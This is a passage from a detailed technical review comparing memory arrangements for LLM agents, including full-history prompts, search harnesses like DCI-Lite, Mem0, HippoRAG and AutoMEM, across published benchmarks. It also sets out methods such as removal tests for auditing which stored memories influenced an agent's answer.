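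| Stored as | Similarity search | BM25 | Both, re-ranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts of the original conversation | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries of each session | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

For each wrong answer, a model judged whether the prompt had contained relevant text. Depending on the combination, wrong answers without relevant text made up 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, while wrong answers with it made up only 3.9% to 8.1%. Comparing the second group with the correct answers suggests that GPT-5-mini failed to use relevant text roughly 7% to 10% of the time when it had some.

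Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters much more than the storage format, but with BM25 their results vary by 13 points across storage formats. The 20-point gap between the search methods' averages also comes mostly from BM25's poor scores. The other two search methods differ by 3.8 points on average, less than the 6.4 points between the best and worst storage formats. A developer who already uses similarity search may therefore gain as much from keeping the original text as from a better search method.

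BM25's weakness seems surprising because Sen and colleagues reported good results for grep. A likely reason for the difference is that the software here searched only once, using the words of the question, whereas an agent with grep can choose its own search terms and try again.

The figures for missing text also include both cases where the search missed a stored detail and cases where the system lost the detail when it wrote its facts or summaries. Better searching can't fix the second problem.

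### Remembering a fact and not acting on it

LoCoMo's questions are direct requests for a fact, so it is easy to see that the fact is relevant. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested what happens when a request doesn't mention the relevant fact. They took 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users and tested each one twice, in separate sessions. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall test is the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the behaviour test is a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic.

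They also varied how the user revealed each preference. Some users stated it outright. Others mentioned it in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. Others only hinted at it, for example by asking for tablets that wouldn't make them sleepy.

Four of the 16 systems had the user's entire history in the prompt, about 30,000 tokens on average, so they didn't have to look anything up. GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences users had stated outright but acted on only 37.9% of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Across all three kinds of preference, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on no more than two-thirds of what it could recall.

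A shorter prompt helped a weaker model. Given the full history, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled, compared with 54.6% when it was given Mem0's extracted facts instead. The wording of a memory may matter as well as the length of the prompt, since "has a pollen allergy" is easier to apply than a chat about windy days and watery eyes. Systems acted least often on health preferences, where a mistake can do the most harm.

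Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 had passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test. They repeated each behaviour test with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt. If the agent passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval. If it failed again, they repeated the test with a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They took a pass on this last test to mean that the agent hadn't recognised the preference in the conversation, and a failure to mean that it hadn't applied a preference it was told outright.

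| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Not retrieved | Not recognised | Not applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Hinted at | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

A plain statement in the prompt would therefore have fixed about five in six of these failures. The split between retrieval and recognition is less certain. The agent had recalled all of these preferences when asked, so a usable fact was probably in Mem0's store. If Mem0 failed to retrieve that fact for the picnic question and the agent then couldn't interpret the raw excerpt, the method counts the case as a recognition failure, so some of the 53.0% may be retrieval failures.

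The scoring may also make the agents look worse than they were. To pass, an answer had to reflect the preference better than the same model's answer without any memory. If the model would suggest allergy tablets to anyone planning a spring picnic, remembering the allergy might not improve its answer enough to pass. But the test has no cases where the agent should leave a preference out, so an agent that mentioned the allergy in every conversation would score well.

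### Guidance over a long session

An agent that follows an instruction at first may stop later. Wang (2026) argues in *Nautilus Compass* that coding agents gradually forget their users' constraints over hundreds or thousands of turns, even when a memory system has fetched the right notes. Many developers would recognise this description, but the paper doesn't measure how well agents follow a note as a session gets longer.

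Wang tests a remedy, software that compares each new request with a list of good habits and known mistakes. If the request resembles a mistake, such as inventing an earlier agreement, the software adds a warning to the prompt. Wang gave 20 risky requests to six models, with and without the warning, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840 with the warning, not a significant increase.

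Of the four behaviours scored, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, from 0.800 to 0.871. With four tests, the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck is nearly one in five. Scores for refusing destructive commands fell slightly, with the largest drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang suggests that the warning may have backfired because it quoted the dangerous command.

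Each test was a single request, so the results can't show whether a reminder helps late in a session. A direct test would put one instruction at the start of a long session, give the agent the same chance to follow it after 10, 100 and 500 turns, and count how often the agent does so, both with and without a reminder.

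## Which arrangement scores better in controlled comparisons?

A fair comparison uses the same model, history and questions, and changes only how the history gets into the prompt. In the tests closest to this, the *full prompt*, which contains the whole history, usually scores higher when the history fits in the context window, and searching the history usually scores higher when it doesn't. Some of the best-known scores come from companies that sell one of the products being compared.

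### What the tests ask

LoCoMo contains ten long conversations between pairs of invented speakers, with nearly 2,000 questions about them. Some questions need a single fact, while others need several facts from different sessions or a calculation with dates. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) lists the longest conversation at 19,242 tokens, so almost any current model can read a whole one at once.

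The histories in MemoryAgentBench are much longer, from 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, give the agent each history in pieces, with an instruction to memorise it. Their questions then test four abilities:

- *Accurate retrieval* means finding the right passage, for example to pick the next event in a novel.
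- *Test-time learning* means picking up a skill from examples in the history, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories.
- *Long-range understanding* means using the whole text, for example to summarise a novel.
- *Selective forgetting* means using the newer of two contradictory facts.

Agent-trajectory tests use questions about the log of an agent's own actions. One question about a web-browsing session is which step took the agent back from a product page and how many times it had scrolled before that. A summary of what the agent learned about the product would not help, because the answer depends on the order of its actions.

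### Ten systems on the same tasks

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the full prompt with seven memory systems and a search harness. SimpleMem condenses the history into short notes. LightMem and PlugMem divide it among several stores, and HippoRAG and AMA-Agent turn it into graphs of items joined by labelled links. Mem-T and MemRL use reinforcement learning to improve how they store or select memories.

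The harness, DCI-Lite, keeps the history as plain text, with no such processing in advance. The model searches that text with grep and reads the parts it needs. A variant, DCI-Lite+Sum, brings the total to ten systems.

Most of the tests used Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, to write the memories, answer the questions and grade the answers. Mem-T used a smaller model trained for the purpose, and all the agents in the household game used Qwen2.5-7B.

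| Test | Full prompt | DCI-Lite | Best of the seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 61.5 | 45.0 | 66.5 (Mem-T) |
| Logs of a household game | 26.9 | 32.2 | 26.0 (Mem-T) |
| Logs of web browsing | 43.9 | 37.2 | 32.1 (Mem-T) |
| Logs of database queries | 35.4 | 25.5 | 23.0 (HippoRAG) |
| HotpotQA | 58.0 | 87.5 | 83.5 (HippoRAG) |
| MemoryAgentBench, average of four parts | 38.0 | 34.5 | 39.0 (HippoRAG and PlugMem) |
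| Playing the household game | 46.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 (SimpleMem and LightMem) |
| Shopping | 32.8 | 33.3 | 38.3 (LightMem) |
| Travel planning | 12.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 (HippoRAG) |

DCI-Lite had the best average rank over nine tests, 3.67, followed by the full prompt with 4.00 and HippoRAG with 4.17. The gap between the first two is a total of three places across the nine tests. The full prompt scored higher than DCI-Lite on five of them, but its average rank was worse because it came last of the ten systems on HotpotQA and on travel planning. Without HotpotQA, the full prompt's average rank would be 3.25 and DCI-Lite's would be 3.88.

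HotpotQA questions link two Wikipedia articles, and in this test the agents had to find the answers among 9,811 passages. DCI-Lite beat the full prompt by 29.5 points. On LoCoMo, where the history was about 26,000 tokens by Chen and colleagues' count and fitted in the window, DCI-Lite lost to the full prompt by 16.5 points. Chen and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a search harness becomes valuable when a model can't read everything at once.

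On HotpotQA, however, the "full prompt" held only about 900 tokens per question by Chen and colleagues' figures, compared with 19,800 on LoCoMo, so the model can have received only a tiny part of the collection. The 29.5-point difference therefore shows how much searching helps when the prompt leaves out nearly everything, but not how a harness compares with a large context window filled to the limit.

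Scores are closer on the agent logs because the full prompt averaged about 32,800 tokens per question there. It scored 6.7 points higher than DCI-Lite on web browsing and 9.9 higher on database queries, but 5.3 lower on the household game, so the full prompt can score lower even when the history fits in the window.

### Answers that a system stores but doesn't deliver

The seven memory systems did poorly on the agent logs. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether the answers to 60 questions could still be recovered from what each system had stored. HippoRAG had kept 10% of the answers, SimpleMem 35%, AMA-Agent 83% and PlugMem 98%.

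HippoRAG loses answers when it builds its graph, because it records only relations between named things. It leaves out details such as a step number or a scroll, so no search can recover them later.

PlugMem keeps the raw log, which still contains nearly every answer, yet it averages only 20% across the three kinds of log. Its software picks one of three stores by comparing embeddings and returns a compact note. If the note omits the relevant step, the model cannot retrieve more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model should be able to make a follow-up request.

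Better retrieval would probably help, but retrieval can't account for the whole gap between 98% and 20%. GPT-5.5 did the reading in the check, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B answered the questions in the test. Qwen3-32B averaged only 35% with the full log in the prompt and 32% with DCI-Lite, which allows follow-up requests. So a better retrieval method might have raised PlugMem's score by about 15 points. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the model failing to work out the answer from information it had been given.

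### Tasks the agent has to carry out

In the last three rows of the table, the agents had to complete a task instead of answering questions about one. Most of the systems' scores were within random variation of each other. In the household game, for example, the full prompt beat SimpleMem and LightMem by only two successes out of 60 attempts. Travel planning is an exception, because the full prompt trailed DCI-Lite by 6 points, and Chen and colleagues put the random variation there at about 1 point. But that test has only 30 tasks, and they had to build an approximate version of its simulated environment.

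They also tried a different kind of memory in the household game. They used a few expert runs to write a sheet of rules for winning, which they put in the system prompt. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 71.7%, far higher than with any of the memory systems. Those systems mostly recorded what had happened in particular games, whereas the sheet gave a procedure for each type of task. The agent still failed 17 times, often because the right move depended on something a fixed rule couldn't cover, such as what it was already holding. Training the model on the game raised success to 86.7%.

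The content of the memory therefore mattered more here than how it reached the model. But a person had to write the sheet, and a support agent that only saves notes on individual refunds may never produce anything like it.

### AutoMEM

DCI-Lite came last on LoCoMo, where the systems that organise information in advance did well. Chen and colleagues therefore designed *AutoMEM*, a harness that also has an index. At each step, the model chooses one of four actions:

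- search the raw text for a pattern
- read a record by its identifier
- query the index
- send a short history to the answering model in full

Another model call then judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the call names what is missing and the loop continues.

AutoMEM scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, 22.3 points above DCI-Lite and 5.8 above the full prompt. Its lead over Mem-T was 0.8 points, which is within random variation. AutoMEM also had the best average rank, 3.10, compared with 4.10 for DCI-Lite and 4.93 for the full prompt. These ranks count the four parts of MemoryAgentBench separately, so they are not comparable with the 3.67 and 4.00 above.

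To reach its higher accuracy, AutoMEM used 24,800 tokens per LoCoMo question, compared with 19,800 for the full prompt. A version that makes a single pass and can't send the full history used 6,900 tokens and scored 63.5%, still slightly above the full prompt's score. Both versions also use about 5,500 tokens per question to build the index.

AutoMEM combines the two arrangements, which may be why it does well on such different tests. But Chen and colleagues designed it after seeing how the other systems had done on these tests, so its lead could shrink on new ones.

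### The same test with a larger window

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which has a 128,000-token window, and GPT-4.1-mini, which has a window of about a million tokens. Their full-prompt agent drops the oldest text when a history is too long. EventQA, which tests models on what happens next in a novel, uses novels averaging 534,000 tokens, so GPT-4o-mini had less than a quarter of a typical novel in its prompt. It scored 59.0%, compared with 74.6% when the harness searched the whole novel with BM25, the ranked keyword search. GPT-4.1-mini, which could hold the whole novel, scored 82.6% with the full prompt and 76.4% with BM25.

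Here are the scores for GPT-4.1-mini on one test of each ability. MIRIX is a memory system in which agents can look things up repeatedly.

| Test | Average history (tokens) | Full prompt | BM25 | Similarity search | MIRIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next event in a novel | 534,000 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Film recommendations | 1,440,000 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Summary of a novel | 172,000 | 41.9 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
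| Contradictory facts | 262,000 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The full prompt's largest lead is on summaries, as expected, since ten retrieved passages can't represent a whole novel. BM25 scores higher on contradictory facts, even though the entire list of facts fits in the context window. This is likely because a keyword search puts the old and new versions of a fact close together, without thousands of unrelated facts between them.

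The harness ran the BM25 and similarity searches, so those columns show results for automatic retrieval. MIRIX comes closest to a model that runs its own searches, and it scored lower than the full prompt on all four tests. But MIRIX rewrites the history into its own memories, so it may have lost information before any search began.

By Hu and colleagues' own figures, only five of twelve retrieval agents beat plain GPT-4o-mini on accurate retrieval, although they conclude that most did. BM25, three similarity searches and HippoRAG scored from 53.8% to 65.1%, compared with 49.2% for plain GPT-4o-mini, which had the text placed in its prompt. The other seven, including Mem0 with 32.6%, scored lower than plain GPT-4o-mini, even though its prompt was missing much of the text.

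### Extracted facts against the full history

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit of Bricks Technology compared Mem0 with the full history on three benchmarks. GPT-5-nano extracted facts, and the harness put the 20 most relevant ones into the prompt. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both conditions.

| Benchmark | Average history (tokens) | Mem0 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 101,600 | 49.0% | 82.4% |
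| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 | 62.5% | 69.8% |

The questions in PersonaMem v2 are about a user's habits and preferences, the kind of lasting facts that extraction is designed to keep. On the other two benchmarks, Mem0 often lost the detail needed to answer a question. One user had mentioned being a marketing specialist at a startup, but the memory Mem0 retrieved recorded only that the user had managed interns there. Another had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but Mem0 supplied the old number.

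A stronger model than the small GPT-5-nano might have extracted more and lost less. In the test by Yuan, Su and Yao from the previous section, GPT-5-mini scored 72.2% on LoCoMo using extracted facts and similarity search, though on fewer questions. The harness ran the search in both studies, so neither tests whether a model would do better by writing its own queries.

Mem0 became cheaper than putting the full history in the prompt at about the tenth question. Extracting the facts from a LongMemEval history cost about 4.4 cents, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. With the full history, the first question cost 2.65 cents and each later one cost about 0.36 cents because of prompt caching. After 20 questions, Mem0 had cost 26% less overall.

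But Mem0 also answered fewer questions correctly. After 20 questions, it had cost about 0.71 cents per correct answer, compared with 0.57 cents for the full history. These two costs don't become equal until about the 37th question.

Both calculations assume that the cache never expires. If a user returns once a week, the full history costs 2.65 cents every time, so Mem0 is cheaper from the second question. Measured by cost per correct answer, it would be cheaper from the fourth.

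### Scores from companies that sell memory tools

For *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta put LoCoMo's conversations into ordinary files and gave a GPT-4o mini agent tools for similarity search and grep. The agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% Mem0 had reported for the best version of its own product, which stores memories in a graph. Letta argues that models are good with file tools because they saw many examples in training, and that an agent's skill at searching matters more than the type of store.

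Letta sells a platform for building agents, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need a separate memory product. Mem0 offers a paid cloud version of its memory software, according to LLM Agents Survey's *Memory, Tools & Actions*, so it benefits if customers believe they do need one.

The two companies also disagree about an earlier LoCoMo score that Mem0 published for MemGPT, the system that Letta's founders created. Letta says that its researchers found no way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without substantially rewriting MemGPT's code, and that Mem0 didn't respond when asked how it had produced the score. This is Letta's account, and it doesn't show that Mem0's result is wrong. But a score that the system's own developers can't reproduce is weak evidence about MemGPT.

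The lead of 5.5 points is weak evidence too. Letta ran its own agent but used the score Mem0 reported for itself, so the two tests may have differed in their instructions or grading. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full LoCoMo conversations with three different instructions for writing the answer, and its F1 score, which depends on word overlap, ranged from 18.7% to 52.9%. Using a model to grade the answers reduces this problem, but they warn that a lenient grader can still reverse the order of the systems.

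Letta's test also provides little evidence about whether an agent will choose to look things up, because GPT-4o mini had to begin every question with a search. The agent in Vercel's test of skills had a choice, and it often didn't open the documentation. Letta didn't test putting the whole conversation in the prompt either, although each conversation would have fitted in GPT-4o mini's context window several times over.

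Anthropic's internal test of the memory tool and context editing compared an agent with these features to one without them, so it doesn't show whether fetching memory works better than placing it in the prompt. The result suggests that an agent on a long search task benefits from saving notes and clearing old results, but the same notes might have worked as well or better if the harness had put them in every prompt.

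### Summaries, keys and vectors

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests how well models use tools. Its fourth version, BFCL V4, compares three kinds of memory: a key-value store, a vector store searched by similarity, and a running summary. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 155 questions for each. Wizwand's *Agentic memory on BFCL V4*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives scores for two models from the Qwen family:

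| Model | Key-value | Vector | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1.5-30B-A3B | 16.8% | 16.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 11.0% | 16.1% | 41.9% |

All six scores match whole numbers of questions out of 155, so they are probably accurate copies, although Wizwand isn't the original source. Both models answered more than twice as many questions with the running summary. A summary is one piece of text, so the model doesn't have to guess a key or write a query to find something in it. The summary may also have been easier to write, which would help because the benchmark tests saving memories as well as reading them. Larger models may be better at using keys and queries, so the gap could be smaller for them.

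Cherif (2026) found the opposite in *AgentMemBench*. On LoCoMo, a vector store returned 57.3% of the relevant sessions among its top five results, while summaries returned 0.5%. Answer quality differed less, with F1 scores of 0.112 for the vector store and 0.046 for summaries. LoCoMo's conversations run over 19 to 28 sessions, and many of its questions are about details that a summary would drop.

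AgentMemBench also includes in-context windowing, which keeps only the last 16 turns of the conversation. This method returned none of the relevant sessions on LoCoMo. Cherif didn't test placing the full conversation in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how well that would work.

The paper's token counts are also hard to use. Cherif reports an average of 5,126 tokens across the three datasets and attributes this to long turns in LoCoMo. But LoCoMo's turns average about 20 tokens, so five retrieved turns should come to about 100.

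### What decides the winner

The full history has to fit in the model's context window, but models can struggle long before the window is full. Hu and colleagues gave o4-mini, a reasoning model, lists of contradictory facts and asked questions that required combining several of them. It answered 80% correctly when the list was 6,000 tokens long and 14% when it was 32,000. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2% on LongMemEval with the full history, slightly less than GPT-5-mini with Mem0's facts. Developers should therefore test the full prompt at the length their agent will reach.

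The type of question matters as much. Chen and colleagues measured how many questions need information from several passages or messages. On LoCoMo, 60.7% did, and the systems that organise the history in advance beat DCI-Lite by 13 to 14 points on average. On HotpotQA and two of the three kinds of agent log, only 9% to 18% did, and the same systems trailed DCI-Lite by 7 to 23 points. This fits the idea that organising helps when answers are scattered, but LoCoMo was the only one of the four tests with a high share of such questions. It is also the only one made up of everyday conversation, which could equally explain the result.

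The wording of the questions can change which system scores higher within a single test. On HotpotQA questions that named both of the things they were about, HippoRAG beat DCI-Lite by 3.1 points, but DCI-Lite won by 11.3 points on questions that named neither. HippoRAG's graph is organised by name, whereas a model that writes its own searches, as in DCI-Lite, can first find out what the question refers to.

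The order can also change with a weaker model. Chen and colleagues repeated the question-answering tests with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. On accurate retrieval, the full prompt's score fell from 82% to 22%, DCI-Lite's from 60% to 28%, and HippoRAG's from 74% to 50%. The small model was bad at reading long prompts and at writing searches, so it did best with HippoRAG, which found the text for it. On test-time learning, the full prompt's score fell only from 52% to 48%, while DCI-Lite's fell from 54% to 20%.

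Chen and colleagues expect the strongest models to benefit most from managing their own memory, but they tested nothing larger than Qwen3-32B. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with that expectation. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini raised MIRIX's average on four tests by 9.7 points, and BM25's by only 1.4. But stronger models are also better at reading long prompts. Given the full prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 78% on questions about a single contradictory fact, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger model may therefore improve both arrangements, leaving it unclear which scores higher.

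Whether it is worth organising the history depends on how many questions will be asked of each store. On the agent logs, Chen and colleagues estimate that LightMem uses fewer tokens in total than DCI-Lite after about 2 questions about the same log, and HippoRAG after about 32. The HippoRAG estimate is doubtful, because their figures show it using 12,800 tokens per question, even excluding those used to build the graph, compared with 8,800 for DCI-Lite. At those rates, HippoRAG's total would always be higher.

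An index is therefore worth building for only some of the shop's data. If a customer has a long email history but writes only twice a year, the agent can search the old emails when he writes. A product manual that hundreds of customers ask about every week is a better candidate, because the shop builds the index once and can use it to answer every later question.

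## Can a person tell what the agent remembered and whether it mattered?

Benchmark scores don't show whether a correct answer came from the agent's memory. Srivastava (2026) points out in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a correct answer may come from the right memory, the wrong one, or what the model learned in training.

Suppose the support agent offers to phone customer 4417, and she complains that she had asked for email. The shop's manager might want to know whether the note about email was in the memory store, whether it was in the prompt when the agent answered, and whether it influenced the answer, because the fix depends on the answers. If the note was never in the store, the agent failed to save it. If it was in the store but not in the prompt, retrieval failed. If it was in the prompt and the agent offered to phone anyway, better retrieval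 won't help.

| What the manager wants to know | Memory placed in the prompt | Memory fetched with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the store contained | The rule file, profile or database as it was that day, if the shop keeps old versions | The same |
| What entered the prompt | The saved prompt shows all of it, but without one there may be no trace | The log shows each query, its time and its result, including searches that found nothing |
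| What influenced the answer | No record, and many entries arrive together | No record, but the query shows what the model asked for, and there are usually fewer entries to test |

### What a log of tool calls shows

In the kettle exchange, the log would contain both of the model's `view` requests and their results, each with a time. Failed searches are logged too, so if the agent searched for "refund", found nothing and told her that the 30 days were over, the manager can find the mistake. A harness that searches automatically can fail in the same way, but nobody will know unless the harness records its queries.

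Users also benefit if the product displays the tool calls. Willison found in 2025 that Claude's chat memory worked through two tools, `conversation_search` and `recent_chats`. He welcomed this because users could see when and how Claude was using their past chats.

But the log leaves out anything the harness placed in the prompt by itself, such as an index or a rule file. It can also include text the model no longer had, because context editing clears old tool results from the prompt but not from the developer's copy. The manager could find both notes in the log and wrongly conclude that the agent still had them an hour later. If the agent made no lookup, the log shows that no note arrived, but not why the agent didn't look.

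### What a saved prompt shows

A harness can save the exact text of every prompt it sends. As long as the provider doesn't edit the prompts afterwards, the saved text is a complete *delivery record*, a log of which memory text entered the prompt on each call. It covers rule files, profiles, search results and fetched files.

The harness has to save each prompt when it sends it. If the manager rebuilds the prompt in August from the customer's current profile, it will contain the August profile instead of the one the agent had in June. Twenty prompts of 30,000 tokens each come to 600,000 tokens, or about 2.4 MB of English text, although most of that is repetition that the harness could store once. Saved prompts also contain customers' personal data, so the shop has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

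Even a complete record doesn't show which memories affected the answer. If the prompt contained a 40-line profile, the manager knows that the model received all 40 lines, but not whether leaving out any one of them would have changed the answer.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent which note it used, or making it cite its sources, may not reveal what it relied on, because a citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalls an answer from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The support agent could do this with the shop's return policy. Many shops accept returns within 30 days, so the model might produce that figure without using the rule file and cite the file anyway.

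Explanations have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, reviews studies in which models chose an answer before writing their reasoning, or omitted from that reasoning the part of the input that had led to the answer. The audit itself tests whether a legal answer depends on the clause the model names.

One way to check an explanation is to remove a critical piece of the evidence it cites and see whether the model changes its explanation and citations accordingly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) did this with a system that helps investigators review possible money laundering. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.57 on this test, and the paper's full method, which adds checks of this kind, scored 0.76. A model that updates its citations is easier to trust, but the score measures the explanation, and a model could rewrite its explanation and still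 reach the same decision for some other reason.

### The removal test

The closest a developer can get to measuring influence without looking inside the model is to remove or alter one memory and see whether the answer changes. Take the chat in which the agent told customer 4417 that she could return the kettle and offered to confirm by email:

1. Take the saved prompt from that chat, with both notes in it.
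2. Send it to the same model 20 times without changes, and count how often each part of the answer appears.
3. Remove one note, leave everything else alone, and send that version 20 times.
4. Put the note back with a different fact in it, such as 40 days instead of 60, and send that version 20 times.
5. Compare the counts.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the prompt | Accepts the return | Offers to confirm by email |
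|---|---|---|
| Both notes unchanged | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Return note removed | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Return note changed to 40 days | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Contact note removed | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Without the return note, the agent almost always refuses. With 40 days, her return period would have ended on 11 June, five days before she wrote, and the agent refuses every time. So it accepts the return because of the note, and because of the number in it. The contact note raises the rate of email offers by

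$$\frac{18}{20} - \frac{7}{20} = 0.55$$

or 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. These are rates, so they can't settle what caused the one answer she received. The agent offers email in about 7 of 20 chats even without the note. If the note never makes an email offer less likely, it accounts for about 11 of every 18 offers.

Single runs are misleading because an agent's results vary between runs even when its memory doesn't change. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent without memory on each task three times, then three more. On tasks it had solved in most of the first three runs, it failed 9.7% of the later runs.

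Removing one entry at a time also misses duplicates. If the order record includes "return deadline extended to 1 July", the agent will accept the return without the March note, so the note will seem not to matter. The same happens if only the order record is removed. The tester has to remove both to see that the answer depends on them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten entries have 1,024 combinations. Testing 20 entries one by one, with 20 runs for each and 20 with nothing removed, takes 420 calls.

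With tool-based retrieval, the manager can change either the tool result in the saved conversation or the memory store. Editing the tool result and repeating only the final call shows how the agent uses a note it has already fetched. Deleting the note from a copy of the store and restarting the chat also tests what the agent does when it can't find the note. It might open `past_orders.md` instead and find the exception there. Results from this second test vary more because the agent can take different steps each time. If the agent can issue refunds, the refund tool has to be a dummy.

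### Judging what changed

Counting is simple when the agent either accepts a return or refuses it. Longer answers differ in wording on every run, so counting changes requires a judgement about which differences matter. *ConMem* (2026) splits this into two judgements. One model compares an answer written with the memory and an answer written without it, and picks the better one without labels showing which is which. Another decides whether the memory was used and changed the answer. If not, the method records no effect, even if the first model preferred one of the answers. This filters out some random variation, but it relies on a model to recognise the memory's influence from the text.

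Srivastava uses the test to choose memories before the agent answers. The method scores the model's answer with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory:

$$\text{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}$$

$$\text{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

Srivastava's method keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. Srivastava intends the second condition to exclude memories whose benefit disappears when the text changes, but the formula doesn't do that. A memory that scores 1 in its original form and 0 when altered has a stability of 1, so it passes.

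In a test with 87 examples, the method rejected 99% of harmful memories, but it did so using the benchmark's existing labels for which memories were harmful. It also needs the correct answer to calculate the scores. A manager who only wants to know whether a note changed an answer doesn't need the labels or the correct answer.

### When removing and altering give different results

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to agents that learn from past tasks. Some memories were raw records of earlier runs, and others were lessons condensed from them. Zhao and colleagues emptied the memories, replaced them with irrelevant ones, shuffled the steps in the raw records, and corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

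Emptying or replacing the raw records lowered success on most tasks, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. The most telling case is ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols barely lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. A developer who tried only removal would have concluded that the agent was using the lessons' advice. This is why the test on customer 4417's notes includes a version with 40 days.

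Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why agents ignore lessons, including that many lessons are vague and that the model already knows enough for some tasks. A note that grants 60 days is much more specific than a general lesson, so an agent may well use it more reliably.

The tests also compare average success rates, which can hide a lesson's effect. If a lesson turns five failures into successes and five successes into failures, the average stays the same even though ten results changed. Lee and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of change separately.

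Researchers with access to a model's weights can also estimate a memory's influence from the model's internal calculations. Zhao and colleagues did this with models from the open Qwen3 family. The condensed lessons contributed little to the output, the raw records somewhat more, and the steps of the current task most of all. A company that uses Claude or GPT through a commercial interface can't run this analysis.

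### What ordinary retrieval logs can't settle

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if the harness always retrieves the same number of notes, a developer can't learn the value of each memory from ordinary logs by comparing how often the agent succeeds with different notes. In that case, this comparison can't replace the removal test, which takes many calls.

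Suppose the harness retrieves exactly two notes for every question, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time whichever two they are. No matter how long the log gets, it can't show whether the notes helped. The agent might succeed 40% of the time without notes and gain 10 points from each one, or it might succeed 60% of the time without any. Retrieving a single note for some questions would distinguish the two cases, because the agent would succeed on 50% of those questions in the first case and 60% in the second.

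Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found none whose logs were enough to determine the value of even one memory. Notes that always reach the agent together cause a similar problem. If both of customer 4417's notes are in one file, a log of file reads can't be used to separate their effects. The manager can still separate them with the removal test by editing one note out of the file.

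Behnam addresses this by varying the number of retrieved memories and including relevant ones that the harness has rarely retrieved. On a shared collection of HotpotQA passages, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. The change lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on HotpotQA and raised it by 2.7 points on LoCoMo.

An agent that fetches its own files varies how many it opens without any such change. But if it opens more files for harder questions, those files may appear in more of the failures and look harmful when they aren't. The values are also averages over many questions, so even a good estimate wouldn't explain one customer's answer.

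### How summarising breaks the trail

Sometimes the manager has to check whether a memory is true. According to the note, customer 4417 has 60 days to return any purchase, but the employee who wrote to her in March may have meant only the replacement for the damaged item. The manager has to read the original conversation to find out. If a background process has since shortened the note to "has flexible return terms" and merged it with facts from other chats, nothing in the profile identifies that conversation.

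Willison's extracted ChatGPT profile shows how little evidence of a memory's source may remain. One entry describes him as a birdwatcher who is especially fond of pelicans and gives its basis as numerous conversations between June and October 2024, without identifying any of them. OpenAI had already stated in its 2024 announcement of saved memories that they "aren't linked to specific conversations".

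Lee and colleagues describe a failure caused by the missing link. ExpeL, a system that turns past runs into rules, had stored a lesson that a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run that produced the lesson contradicted it. The agent followed the lesson and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

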